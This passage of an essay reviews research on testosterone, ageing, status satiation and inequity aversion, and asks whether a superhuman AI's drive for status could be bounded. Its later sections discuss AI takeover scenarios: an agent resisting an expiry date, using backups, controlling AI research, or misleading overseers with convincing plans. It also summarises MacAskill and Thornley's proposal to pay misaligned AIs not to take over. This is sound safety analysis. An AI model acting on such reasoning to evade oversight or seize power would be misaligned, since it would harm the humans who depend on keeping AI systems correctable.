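Earlier studies had mostly compared fathers with other men at a single point in time, so men with low testosterone may have been more likely to become fathers. But Scientific American's *Fatherhood, Childcare, and Testosterone* reports that future fathers in Cebu had started with higher testosterone than the men who stayed single. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had lower levels than those who did none. Their levels at 21 hadn't predicted how much childcare they would do, which suggests that low testosterone beforehand hadn't made them involved fathers.

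But these men had both found partners and become fathers, and either change could lower testosterone. Among the Cebu men with partners, fathers' testosterone was only about 0.13 standard deviations lower than non-fathers', according to *Challenging the challenge hypothesis on testosterone in fathers* by Meijer, van IJzendoorn and Bakermans-Kranenburg.

Bakermans-Kranenburg, Verhees and colleagues (2022), in *Is paternal oxytocin an oxymoron?*, followed 73 first-time fathers from about four weeks before the birth to five weeks after it. Their testosterone fell modestly, by an average of about 0.27 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The decline may have begun earlier in the pregnancy, in which case these measurements missed part of it. Another follow-up, of 51 fathers, found no significant fall, according to the podcast research notes DOAC (2026), but a sample that small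 could easily miss a modest effect.

Two teams reviewed the wider evidence in 2019 and disagreed about how much to trust it. Meijer and her colleagues combined 20 comparisons covering 4,150 men. Fathers' testosterone was 0.22 standard deviations lower than other men's, a small difference that left the two groups overlapping by 91%. Small studies tended to find the largest differences, and none of the six comparisons with more than 200 men found a clear one. When the team corrected for studies that researchers had probably left unpublished, the difference almost disappeared.

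In *Pair-bonding, fatherhood, and the role of testosterone*, Grebe, Sarafin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 to 0.19 between fatherhood and lower testosterone. They judged the effect real despite selective reporting in the literature. It is about as large as the difference in testosterone between an average man of 20 and an average man of 32.

Testosterone probably falls somewhat around the birth of a child, mainly in men who help look after the child, and then partly recovers. A comparison of two Tanzanian peoples supports the link with childcare. Fathers had much lower testosterone than other men among the Hadza, whose fathers spend a lot of time with their children, but not among the Datoga, herders whose fathers are often away. However, the Hadza comparison included only 25 men, and *Do Child Gender Stereotypes Mediate Associations Between Human Fathers’ Testosterone Levels*,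 a preregistered study by Witte, de Waal and colleagues, did not find that testosterone consistently predicted how involved fathers were.

Changes in testosterone with age also don't match the homicide figures very closely. In the data that Grebe and colleagues use, testosterone falls much more between 20 and 30 than between 30 and 40, yet men's homicide rate doesn't fall until their early forties. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* notes that testosterone may not decline with age in non-industrial societies. If men there also become less violent as they get older, something else must be responsible.

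Researchers know less about women. Women's testosterone rises during pregnancy, and mothers afterwards have lower levels than women without children, according to *Hormonal and behavioral responses to an infant simulator in women*. Across six comparisons covering 1,234 women, Meijer and colleagues found an average difference of 0.26 standard deviations, about the same as in men. But the difference may not last. In a sample of older Americans, *Testosterone Levels Are Negatively Associated with Childlessness in Males* found lower testosterone in fathers than in childless men, but no such difference among 669 women. None of these studies tested whether mothers became less interested in status.

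### Does the desire for status fade too?

Data on homicide and testosterone are evidence about violence and the pursuit of mates, but much weaker evidence about the status drive. A man of fifty who no longer gets into fights may still badly want to be captain of his golf club.

An older man may also have better ways of getting status than he did at twenty. Prestige depends on skill and knowledge, which can take decades to build, so some people may stop fighting because they no longer need to. Parenthood, though, can give someone a new reason to compete. Meijer and colleagues mention the suggestion that fathers' testosterone recovers partly because men with more children to provide for face more social competition.

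Surveys of values measure the desire more directly. In the European Social Survey, people answer questions developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, rating how much they resemble someone who, for example, wants others to admire what he does. Older people generally value this sort of achievement less than younger people do. This suggests the desire itself weakens somewhat with age, although such surveys compare people born in different decades, who may always have differed. Some older people may also care less about recognition because they have already had plenty.

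Ageing rulers are the obvious counterexample. Robert Mugabe was 93 when the army forced him out as president of Zimbabwe in 2017. Paul Biya won an eighth term as president of Cameroon in 2025, at the age of 92. These men are poor evidence of how most people age, because fear of prison or revenge can keep a ruler in office after he has stopped wanting it, and people who become president probably have an unusually strong status drive to begin with. But they do show that old age alone can't be relied on to make a powerful person leave. A president, like the old man in the table who has guards, doesn't need physical strength to keep his position.

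The evidence is therefore stronger for a decline in violent competition than for a decline in the desire for status. Much of the decline in violence could occur because fighting becomes more dangerous or less useful, even if people want status as much as before.

### Death and succession

Death removes even a ruler whom nobody else can remove. *Succession Dominates Alpha Male Replacement in Despotic Rhesus Monkeys* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 cases in which a new alpha male took over a group of rhesus monkeys in the Taihang Mountains of China. In eight cases the previous alpha had died or disappeared, and in two the group had split.

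A subordinate pushed out a living alpha only once. The old alpha was about 29 and gave way to threats without a fight, then stayed in the group for another four years. These monkeys have an extremely strict hierarchy, which may help an alpha keep his position for as long as he is in the group.

An alpha that disappears hasn't always died. One of the eight missing alphas had left with several females, and the researchers describe only one falling ill and dying. Leadership also changes differently in other species. In siamangs, a kind of gibbon, four of six replacements followed a death or disappearance, but among lar gibbons, outsiders seized the top position in 14 of 20 cases.

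Death limits how long one male can dominate, but the hierarchy continues after he dies. In eight of the eleven rhesus cases, the new alpha had ranked second or third. The change can also endanger newborns, since more of them died after a new alpha took over than before.

Human successions can go much worse. Alexander the Great never lost a major battle, and by 323 BC he ruled an empire that stretched from Greece to the edge of India. He died that year at 32, after a short illness, leaving a half-brother whom the generals thought unfit to rule and an unborn son. The generals made both king and governed in their names. Within fifteen years, rivals had killed both kings, and the generals were fighting each other for pieces of the empire. Much of Alexander's power had come from his own skill and his soldiers' loyalty to him, which he could not pass on to his heirs.

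The prospect of death also limits how much a high position is worth. If a person has the same chance *m* of dying every year, he can expect to hold a position for about 1/*m* years, provided that nothing else removes him. If the position gives him *b* a year, it is worth about

*b/m*.

Suppose a high-status position gives a man a benefit *b* for each year he holds it, and winning it requires a sacrifice of 15*b*. If his yearly chance of dying is 2%, the position is worth 50*b* and he should compete for it, but if the chance is 10%, it is worth only 10*b* and he should not. Someone who never died and cared equally about every future year would find the position worth any finite sacrifice.

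This limit is weaker for people who care about what happens after they die. A founder who wants his family to rule may go on collecting power for his grandchildren.

A ruler's mortality also gives his rivals a reason to be patient. A second-ranked monkey may inherit the top position without a fight if he outlives the alpha. People living under a bad king can hope his successor will be better, which may make them less willing to risk a revolt.

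### An agent with no natural lifespan

A father's testosterone falls after a birth without any threat from other people, so this bound is internal. It is separate from the status drive, though, and works more like a timetable that makes competition more or less attractive at different stages of life. If programmers gave an artificial agent only the drive, for example by rewarding it for being admired, they would leave out the timetable, and the agent could want admiration just as much after a thousand years.

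The programmers could make the agent's reward for a given amount of admiration shrink on a schedule, for example by halving it every ten years, so that it fell to an eighth after thirty. But a superhuman agent might need far less than ten years to reach the top, and it might keep its position afterwards for other reasons. It might also foresee the change and try to prevent it, much as some men take testosterone to reverse the effects of age. The programmers would also have to decide whether the agent should have some equivalent of a newborn child, which temporarily gives a father something more urgent to do than compete.

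Mortality would not restrain a superhuman agent that kept backups. If one machine failed, a copy on another could carry on with the same skills and memories. The agent's position would not fall vacant or pass to an untrained successor, and rivals could not count on outliving it.

Humans might try to give a superhuman agent an expiry date in place of death, much as some countries limit presidents to two terms. But if the agent wanted to continue, humans would have to enforce the date against it, and they would lose. The date would hold only if the agent were willing to stop. Human mortality is not a model for that willingness, because people die whether or not they are willing.

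## Whether the desire for status is ever satisfied

An agent that willingly stopped competing for status would need its own reason to stop, and the most familiar reason is having had enough. A man who has eaten enough leaves food on his plate even if it's free and nobody would mind if he finished it. It is hard to say whether the desire for status can be satisfied in this way, partly because people use "enough" to mean several different things.

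### Diminishing returns, satiation and first place

A novelist's tenth literary prize probably pleases her less than her first. If each new prize pleases her less than the last but still pleases her a little, prizes have diminishing returns for her. She reaches satiation when more status adds nothing she wants, so an eleventh prize would leave her no more content. The ranking itself can also set a ceiling, since a chess champion can't rise above first place even if he may want to rise as much as ever.

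Suppose that nobody punishes a man for seeking status and that he feels no discomfort at being ahead. Status of *s* is worth ln(1 + *s*) to him, and each unit costs him *c* in effort, so he tries to make this as large as possible:

*ln(1 + s) − cs*

A little more status is worth 1/(1 + *s*) per unit, which shrinks as he rises but never reaches zero. He stops where this equals the cost:

*s = 1/c − 1*

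The last column of the table shows what he does if he also has a satiation point at 20, where the value of status stops growing.

| Cost of each unit, *c* | Where he stops with diminishing returns only | Where he stops if value goes flat at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 20 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | 20 |

When each unit of status requires a sacrifice of 0.1, he stops at 9 whether or not he has a satiation point, so an observer couldn't tell if he had one. The difference appears only when the sacrifice becomes small. Diminishing returns stop an agent only when the next unit is worth less than the sacrifice it requires, so an agent that gave up almost nothing for status would go on collecting it even when it was barely worth having. Satiation would stop that agent at 20, however small the sacrifice.

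Reaching first place limits status competition less well than satiation would. Someone who cares only about rank can't rise any further once he is first, but he isn't satisfied in second place, however much people respect him. He also has to compete again if somebody overtakes him. A superhuman agent that cared only about rank would reach this limit only after it had put every human below it.

### Wanting respect and wanting to be ahead

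A satiation point is easier to imagine if people want a certain amount of respect than if they want more than their neighbours have. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tried to find out which is true.

The first study was a laboratory experiment with 226 students in groups of five. The students rated one another's status from invented personality scores. Each student then received a false report of the group's ratings, which put their own status at 4 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average status of the others at 4 or 6. They then answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and satisfaction with life.

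Students felt better when their own status was high, and also when other people's was low. Those with a 6 felt better if the others had a 4 than if everyone had a 6, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth concluded that the students cared only about their status relative to others.

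However, the researchers had told the students that the ratings would help decide who led a later exercise. A student with the only 6 could expect to lead, but equal ratings gave nobody an advantage, whether they were all 6 or all 4. A student who wanted to lead, but didn't otherwise care about being ahead, might have reacted the same way.

Their second study was an online survey of 715 people. It measured "positionality", the weight that someone gives to relative status, from 0 for none at all to 1 for caring about nothing else. Economists had already used this index to study income. If *x* is a person's own status, *x̄* is the average status of everyone else and *γ* is the index, the person values the situation at

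*x/x̄^γ*.

In one question, option A gave the participant a status of 5 while everyone else averaged 6. Option B gave the participant 4.5 while everyone else averaged 4. Choosing B means giving up half a point of respect to be above the others. The two options are equally good when

*γ = ln(4.5/5)/ln(4/6) ≈ 0.26*,

so someone who chooses B has an index above 0.26. Seven versions of the question varied the participant's own status in B, and each participant saw only one of them.

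| Own status in B (others have 4) | Index at which A and B are equally good | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

From these answers, Anderson and Hildreth estimated an average index of 0.52, meaning that participants on average gave relative status about as much weight as their own level of respect. When they asked which option would make participants happier, the estimate was 0.56. Men and narcissistic people were no more competitive than others in either study.

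One weakness of the survey is that Option A always put the participant below everyone else, at 5 against 6, so people who hated being looked down on but had no wish to be superior could have chosen B. No version offered a choice between being equal to others and being above them.

*Status and subjective well-being* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2024) reports the laboratory experiment again, with a slightly different measure of well-being, and adds a second experiment with 405 students. Before getting their ratings, about half of these students wrote about the values most important to them, and the rest, the control group, wrote about values that mattered less to them. The table leaves out the students who wrote about their most important values. Higher numbers mean greater well-being.

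| Own status | Others' status | First experiment | Second experiment, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

Being below everyone else made students unhappy in both experiments, but being above everyone else made them happier only in the first. In the second, control students with the only high rating were not significantly happier than those in groups of equals. With roughly fifty students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the evidence that people want to be ahead is clearly weaker than the evidence that they dislike being behind.

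Students who had written about their most important values did particularly well in groups where everyone had a 6, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.08 for the control group. So people may benefit more from shared respect when they are thinking about something other than rank.

The 2024 article also weakens some earlier evidence that feeling higher in status makes people happier. When several laboratories repeated the experiment in which participants imagined meeting someone less respected, the effect did not appear and, if anything, went slightly the other way.

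Older research by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Steven Blader supports the less competitive view. They found that people's self-esteem depended on whether they felt respected in their group, and very little on whether they felt more respected than other members. Anderson and Hildreth object that self-esteem may work differently from happiness. But if Tyler and Blader are right, a group could satisfy all its members at once, and people could stop wanting more status once they had ordinary good standing.

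### Whether people with status want less of it

Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) concluded in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* that having high status makes people want it more, which suggests that status doesn't satisfy people the way food does.

Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2020), in *The more you have, the more you want?*, also found that people of higher social class had a stronger desire for wealth and status. Zhechen Wang describes the research on wealth in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. The team surveyed more than 1,000 Americans, then used answers from over 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions. In both samples, better-off people had a stronger desire for wealth.

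Ambitious people may simply be more likely to get rich, so the team also ran experiments. Participants imagined starting a new life in a country called Bimboola, where the researchers randomly assigned them to a richer or poorer group. The richer group chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury holidays, and the poorer group among shabby houses and cheap old cars. Afterwards, the richer group expressed a greater desire for wealth and agreed more with statements such as "My wealth defines who I am". Wang thinks this stronger identification with wealth explains the greater desire for it.

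Spending a few minutes imagining being a millionaire may not have the same effect as being one for twenty years. One of the survey statements, "I want to have lots of money", also doesn't distinguish wanting more money from wanting to keep what one has. A rich woman could agree with it without wanting any more.

The same doubt applies to a study of restaurant reviewers on Yelp, which gives some of its best contributors an "elite" badge. In *The disproportion of crowd wisdom*, Yu and Margolin (2021) compared 367 reviewers who gained the badge with 367 similar reviewers who didn't. After getting it, the new elites reviewed a greater variety of restaurants and more expensive ones, which Yu and Margolin interpret as displays of status. But Yelp reconsiders the badge every year, so the reviewers may have been trying not to lose it. Yu and Margolin cite earlier research in which people worked harder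 to keep status than to gain it.

Low-ranking people may also say they want less status because they expect to fail. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) tested hierometer theory, which holds that self-esteem tracks a person's rank. According to the theory, high self-esteem encourages people to assert themselves, while low self-esteem makes them avoid contests they would probably lose. A junior clerk who shows no interest in becoming director may want the job as much as anyone but have given up on it. If so, surveys underestimate the desire for status at the bottom, and we can learn little about whether gaining status satisfies that desire by comparing the answers of low-ranking and high-ranking people.

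Having status and wanting it are partly separate. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) found that feeling respected was linked to better psychological health, and wanting more status to worse. The link between wanting more status and worse health was no weaker among people who already felt highly respected. Mahadevan and Jordan (2021), in *Desperately Seeking Status*, asked 676 people how much status they felt they had and how much they wanted it. Grandiose narcissists, who are bold and immodest, were especially likely to feel that others admired them, yet they also wanted status more than other people did.

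Holding power also seems to make people want status more. In *Asymmetric Effects of Holding Power Versus Status*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2023) found this effect across four studies, though holding status didn't necessarily make people want power. Powerful people who lacked status also became competitive towards those who had it. An agent that had human-like drives and could defeat everyone, but had nobody's respect, might feel the same way.

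Other evidence suggests that most people do have limits. In a study published in 2022, the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked people in 33 countries to imagine their ideal life and choose a lottery prize to go with it, from $10,000 to $100 billion. In most of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less. A lottery prize takes no work to earn, so the effort of earning more can't explain their choice, although some may have worried about what a larger fortune would do to their lives.

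*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports a similar result for happiness from a survey of 13,000 people in 49 countries. Only about 15% said their ideal was to be as happy as possible. About a quarter didn't want to be any happier than they were, even though they were below the top of the scale. If people want only a limited amount of money and happiness, the same may well be true of status, but neither study measured that. The experiments in which people felt obliged to take a lower rank don't settle the question either, because those people may have wanted a higher one.

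These findings are easier to reconcile if people differ widely in how much status it takes to satisfy them. Someone content as deputy head of a school stays there, while someone who is never content keeps applying for bigger jobs. After thirty years, an unusually large share of the people at the top will be hard to satisfy, even if most people have a modest limit. The limits of ordinary people would then be a poor guide to those of rulers.

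The amount of status that satisfies a person may change. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) found that economic inequality increases the desire for wealth and status. A deputy head who is content with the post might feel less so if the head's salary tripled.

### What someone at the top could still want

A superhuman agent that already has more status than any human may or may not stop competing, depending on what it wants. It might want a wider lead, more admirers or a more secure position, and first place doesn't guarantee any of these.

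Under the formula for positionality, someone with the highest possible rating for respect can still gain by lowering other people's ratings, which widens the margin between them. Suppose a person has the top rating of 7 in a group where everyone else averages 6. With an index of 0.52, the average in the survey, the value of this position is 7/6^0.52, or about 2.8. If the others' average fell to 4, the position's value would rise to about 3.4. An agent with this kind of desire would have a reason to humiliate people already far below it as long as they had any respect left to lose.

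The number of admirers someone might want has no obvious limit either. A village doctor whom every villager admires may want to be famous in the next town, then in the capital. An artificial agent that every human admired might be able to build programs that admired it too. If its programmers had not specified whose admiration counted, it could have as many admirers as it could afford computers to run.

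A less obvious problem is that even an agent with a satiation point may want to protect the status it has. *Economic Inequality Increases the Preference for Status Consumption* notes that anxiety about status affects people at the top as well as those who want to climb, since people at the top can fall. Suppose an agent wants a status of 20 and no more, and has it. If it has a 1% chance of losing its position each year, it can expect to keep it for about 100 years. Cutting the chance to 0.1% extends that to about 1,000 years, and cutting it to 0.01% extends it to about 10,000. Each cut adds more years than the one before, so an agent that cares about the distant future could keep taking precautions long after it stopped wanting to rise.

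Humans could not take a superhuman agent's position directly, but they might build a second superhuman agent that could. Even an agent that was entirely satisfied with its status would therefore have a reason to control what AI researchers work on.

A designer who wanted to rely on satiation would need an agent that cared how much respect it had but not how much others had, and whose wish for security was also limited. Copying would add another difficulty, because a thousand copies that each wanted a status of 20 for themselves would want 20,000 between them. They would be satisfied with a total of 20 only if each counted the others' status as its own.

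### Paying an AI not to take over

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley make a related proposal about resources such as money and computing power, rather than status. They suggest that AI companies should train their systems to treat these resources as having diminishing returns. Such a system would prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

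MacAskill and Thornley are worried about an AI that has acquired a goal its developers never intended, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Humans will shut it down if it tries to take over the world and fails, but they will also shut it down once they discover its goal, so it has little to lose by trying. MacAskill and Thornley want to pay it for cooperating, so that it has more to lose.

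The price depends on how the AI values large amounts. Suppose that it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and that twice as many resources are worth twice as much to it. Humans would then have to offer it more than half the universe. MacAskill and Thornley instead recommend training the AI to value wealth of *w* dollars at roughly

*u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)*,

where a larger *α* makes the AI more cautious. In their main example, *α* is 0.01. The first few hundred dollars are worth a lot to this AI, and after that the curve gets very close to 1 without reaching it. Wealth of $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth almost exactly 1.

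Suppose that the AI thinks humans are only 51% likely to pay what they promise. It prefers an offer of *x* dollars to a 50% chance of the universe if

*0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5*,

which is true when *x* is greater than 100 ln 51, or just over $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. MacAskill and Thornley calculate that a wage of about ten cents a day would have the same value.

Humans can afford to pay off the AI here mainly because *u* has an upper limit. The logarithm in the earlier example also has diminishing returns, but no upper limit. If the AI valued *w* dollars at ln(1 + *w*), and the universe were worth 10^30 dollars, humans would have to offer it about a quarter of the universe. An AI with diminishing returns can therefore still be far too expensive to pay off.

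Making an agent more cautious doesn't always make it safer. MacAskill and Thornley point out that an AI with a much larger *α* would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, because it wants very little but wants to be nearly sure of getting it. Similarly, an agent that needed only a little admiration might get it by the most reliable means, such as tricking a lonely person into depending on it.

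MacAskill and Thornley suggest that risk aversion is a large part of "why humans rarely try to take over the world". This is plausible, and it would help explain why status competition stays bounded. A colonel with a house, a pension and the respect of his officers might enjoy being president, but he would lose everything he has if a coup failed. His restraint depends partly on what he wants and partly on the chance that other people will defeat him. If he knew the coup would succeed, risk aversion would give him no reason not to attempt it.

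The same is true of the AI. If it were certain to win, rebellion would be worth 1 to it, while a guaranteed $394 would be worth 0.98. It would gain only 0.02 by rebelling, but it would risk nothing. MacAskill and Thornley acknowledge that their proposal doesn't work on an AI powerful enough to be nearly sure of success. They hope that somewhat weaker AIs would come first, and that humans could pay them to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

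Steven Byrnes doubts that the payments would work even that well. An offer of money matters to an AI that humans keep confined, because it has no other way to get any. But if the AI is already running businesses and moving money between its own accounts, humans are just one more source of income. And if it can take what it wants without risk, it doesn't need to bargain.

Byrnes sees a dilemma in how much freedom humans give the AI. If they check all its plans, it may do best by giving them plans that sound convincing, whether or not the plans work. If they approve plans they don't understand, it can escape without rebelling.

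A defender could reply that, under the formula above, getting richer doesn't change this AI's choices between gambles, so an AI that owns a million dollars is exactly as unwilling to risk a given sum as one that owns nothing. A rich AI might therefore still refuse to attempt a takeover that could fail. But this answers only part of the objection, since Byrnes is concerned with an AI that runs no risk. Both sides seem to agree that no payment could restrain the superhuman agent. They disagree about how long AI systems will have a lot of freedom while still having a serious chance of losing.

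MacAskill and Thornley also separate the value of an extra dollar from the effort an AI puts into earning it. Rich people tend to work less hard for an extra dollar because effort is still a burden to them. An AI could value each extra dollar less and still work as hard for its thousandth as for its tenth, and MacAskill and Thornley want to train it to do so because that makes it more useful. An AI that sought status this way would be like the man in the first table when each unit takes almost nothing to get.

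A real satiation point could restrain even an agent that was certain to win. If extra status had no value beyond 20 units, the agent would gain nothing by taking over the world to get 21. But it would lose nothing either, so any other desire could be reason enough to do it. An agent that had all the admiration it wanted might still take over to get more computers for its astronomy.

Programmers would also have to check that the satiation point existed. It would have no effect on an agent that had never reached it, and nobody can safely let an agent win everything to see whether it stops. MacAskill and Thornley propose training AIs on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and then testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. They report that in early experiments with language models, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

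## Discomfort at having more than others

Some people stop before satiation, while they still want more, because they feel bad about being so far ahead. A violinist might turn down a third solo because the player beside her, who is just as good, has had none. Economists call this feeling advantageous inequity aversion, because the inequality favours the person who dislikes it. The term *g(s)* represents it in the expression for how far someone will climb, so it could in principle restrain even someone who won every contest.

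### How much discomfort it takes to share

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula that researchers still use. If one person receives *x* and another receives *y*, the first person values the result at

*U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)*.

Each "max" is the gap between the two people if that gap is positive, and zero otherwise, so only one penalty can apply at a time. *α* is how much the first person minds each dollar he is behind, and *β* is how much he minds each dollar he is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is at least 0 but less than 1. They also assume it is no larger than *α*, because people generally mind being behind more.

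In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. If the first player has $10 and gives away *g*, up to half of it, he keeps 10 − *g* and is ahead by 10 − 2*g*. His result is worth

*U = (10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g*.

Each dollar he gives leaves him one dollar poorer but narrows the gap by two, so giving makes him better off only if *β* is above 0.5. With a *β* of 0.6, keeping everything is worth 4 to him and an equal split is worth 5, so he gives away half. With a *β* of 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, so he gives nothing even though he feels some discomfort.

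By this formula, people would give either half or nothing. But in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of players gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that discomfort may grow faster as the gap widens. For example, if discomfort were 0.05 times the square of the gap, the player would keep $7.50 and give away $2.50.

This matters even more for someone who can get further ahead without taking from others. Under the original formula, each extra dollar is worth 1 − *β* to him, which is always positive, so he never has a reason to stop. Under the squared version, he stops when he is 10 ahead. Discomfort can therefore restrain an agent that gains status without taking from others only if the discomfort eventually grows faster than the pleasure of rising.

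Fehr and Schmidt suggested that 40% of people have a *β* of 0.6, 30% have 0.25 and 30% have 0. They chose these shares to fit offers in the ultimatum game, in which the second player can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing. When other economists had the same people play several games, the formula predicted average behaviour better than individual behaviour. A person's *β* in one game may therefore be a poor predictor of what they would do elsewhere.

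The formula also leaves out people who enjoy being ahead and so have a negative *β*. Fehr and Schmidt write that such people "clearly exist" but make almost no difference in the games they studied. Such people could matter a great deal in a contest for status.

### Children who turn down the larger share

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. An experimenter offered treats to two children sitting face to face. One child could accept the offer for both or reject it, in which case neither got anything. Some offers gave each child one treat. Others gave the deciding child one treat and the partner four, or the deciding child four and the partner one. The researchers checked whether children rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones.

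In all seven countries studied, children came to reject offers that gave them less than others, by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada and by 10 in Mexico. Children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject offers that gave them more than others, but several years later. This second aversion did not appear in India, Mexico, Peru or Senegal at the ages tested.

By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, getting four treats when the partner gets one is worth 4 − 3*β* to a child, so the child should refuse only if *β* is above 4/3. Fehr and Schmidt thought even a *β* of 1 very implausible, because someone like that would throw away a dollar to be a dollar less ahead. By contrast, an *α* above 1/3 is enough to make a child refuse one treat when the partner gets four. Either some older children feel much more discomfort at having more than Fehr and Schmidt thought plausible,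 or they have another reason to refuse, such as wanting to look fair to the child across the table.

Blake and colleagues suggest that Western children may worry about their reputation earlier because their parents tend to encourage independence. Alternatively, children may learn a norm of equal division from adults, especially where people often trade with strangers. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why the aversion to having more than others appeared there. Children in the four countries where it did not appear might still develop it as adults.

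*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) found that children aged 8 and 9 refused a larger share only when a partner was present. They may have cared about the partner, or about what the partner would think of them. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) tested 120 Finnish children and found that those aged 5 to 8 preferred throwing something away to having more than another child. It found no sign that the children did this to benefit relatives or to earn favours in return.

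Aversion to having more than others doesn't always grow with age. *Developmental asymmetries in learning to adjust to cooperative and uncooperative environments* (2020) reports no significant change with age in how much 202 participants disliked being ahead. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, found that people can pick up an aversion to having more, or to having less, by learning someone else's preferences. If so, the discomfort is at least partly an internalized norm, and spending time with people who don't share it might weaken it.

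### Guilt and the brain

Disliking being ahead could be a motive of its own or part of a general dislike of inequality. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing neural correlates of context-dependent advantageous- and disadvantageous-inequity aversion*, tried to separate the two by making participants feel guilty. In each round, either the participant or an anonymous partner estimated a number of dots. If the estimate was wrong, the partner had a 50% chance of receiving a painful stimulus, no matter who had made the estimate. The participant then divided a payment between the two of them, believing the partner would never know about this choice.

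Participants felt guiltiest when their own mistake had led to the partner's pain. In those rounds they disliked being ahead of the partner more and being behind less. Participants whose dislike of being ahead rose sharply were no more likely than others to mind being behind less.

In the last of three experiments, participants did the task in a brain scanner. When they felt guilty, the front of the left insula (a fold deep in the brain's outer layer) and two areas of the prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to how far ahead they were. The back of the left insula responded less strongly to how far behind they were. Gao and colleagues compared these patterns with a database of earlier scans and concluded that disliking being ahead involves thinking about other people's minds, whereas disliking being behind is more closely related to emotion and pain.

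The evidence that the two aversions use different parts of the brain is mixed. Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, found similar brain activity whichever person an unequal split favoured. Gao and colleagues object that in designs like this, changing how unequal a split is also changes how much money each person gets, so the scans may reflect the money. *Causal roles of prefrontal and temporo-parietal theta oscillations for inequity aversion* (2023) supports the separation, because applying weak electrical currents to two brain regions affected different aspects of the aversion.

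The guilt experiment is good evidence for an internal bound, because participants became more generous even though they thought their partner would never find out. But they felt guilty because they had hurt someone, not because they were ahead, so someone who got ahead without hurting anybody might not feel guilty.

Sharing the blame may also weaken guilt. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* reports that activity in the back of the insula tracked the harm done divided by the number of people responsible for it. If guilt in an artificial agent worked this way, each of a thousand copies acting together might feel very little of it.

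### Dividing food in private

*The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the Hadza, who share food widely, are especially uncomfortable about having more than others. The study included 117 adults and was published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026.

The researchers met each participant in private and laid out two photographs, one of the participant and one, face down, of somebody from the same camp. They put tokens on the photographs, and people could later exchange the tokens for dried banana chips, a food the Hadza enjoy. A coin toss determined whether the participant started with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the reverse. The participant could then give tokens, take them or leave them where they were. Dolan (2026) explains in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* that earlier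 games had seldom let people take anything, although real food sharing among the Hadza often involves asking or taking.

Among participants who started ahead, 40.9% gave some tokens away, while 30% took even more. Among those who started behind, 58.8% took tokens, often more than they needed for an equal split. The results approached the equality of everyday Hadza sharing only when the person with less could take tokens. The most common choice overall, made more than 21% of the time, was to leave the campmate with nothing, according to Vestal in *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*.

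Participants' choices varied a good deal. Kristopher Smith, who led the study, says in Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026) that some gave tokens away even when they already had fewer. Men and younger people were more likely to share when they were ahead. People with more experience of schooling, paid work and the national Swahili culture were slightly more willing to leave someone else with more than they had themselves. Smith thinks they may have come to respect property rights.

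The starting position had a strong effect, although by Fehr and Schmidt's formula it should not have mattered, because everyone was dividing the same 12 tokens. The formula predicts that a person with a *β* above 0.5 would end with six tokens and a person with a lower *β* would take all 12. Perhaps people feel less responsible for an inequality they leave alone than for one they create.

*Advantageous Inequity Aversion Does Not Always Exist* (2018) reports that participants seemed to dislike being ahead when they decided the split themselves, but to prefer it when they had no say. If people mind arranging an advantage more than having one, status may cause little discomfort, since much of it comes from other people choosing to admire or defer to someone.

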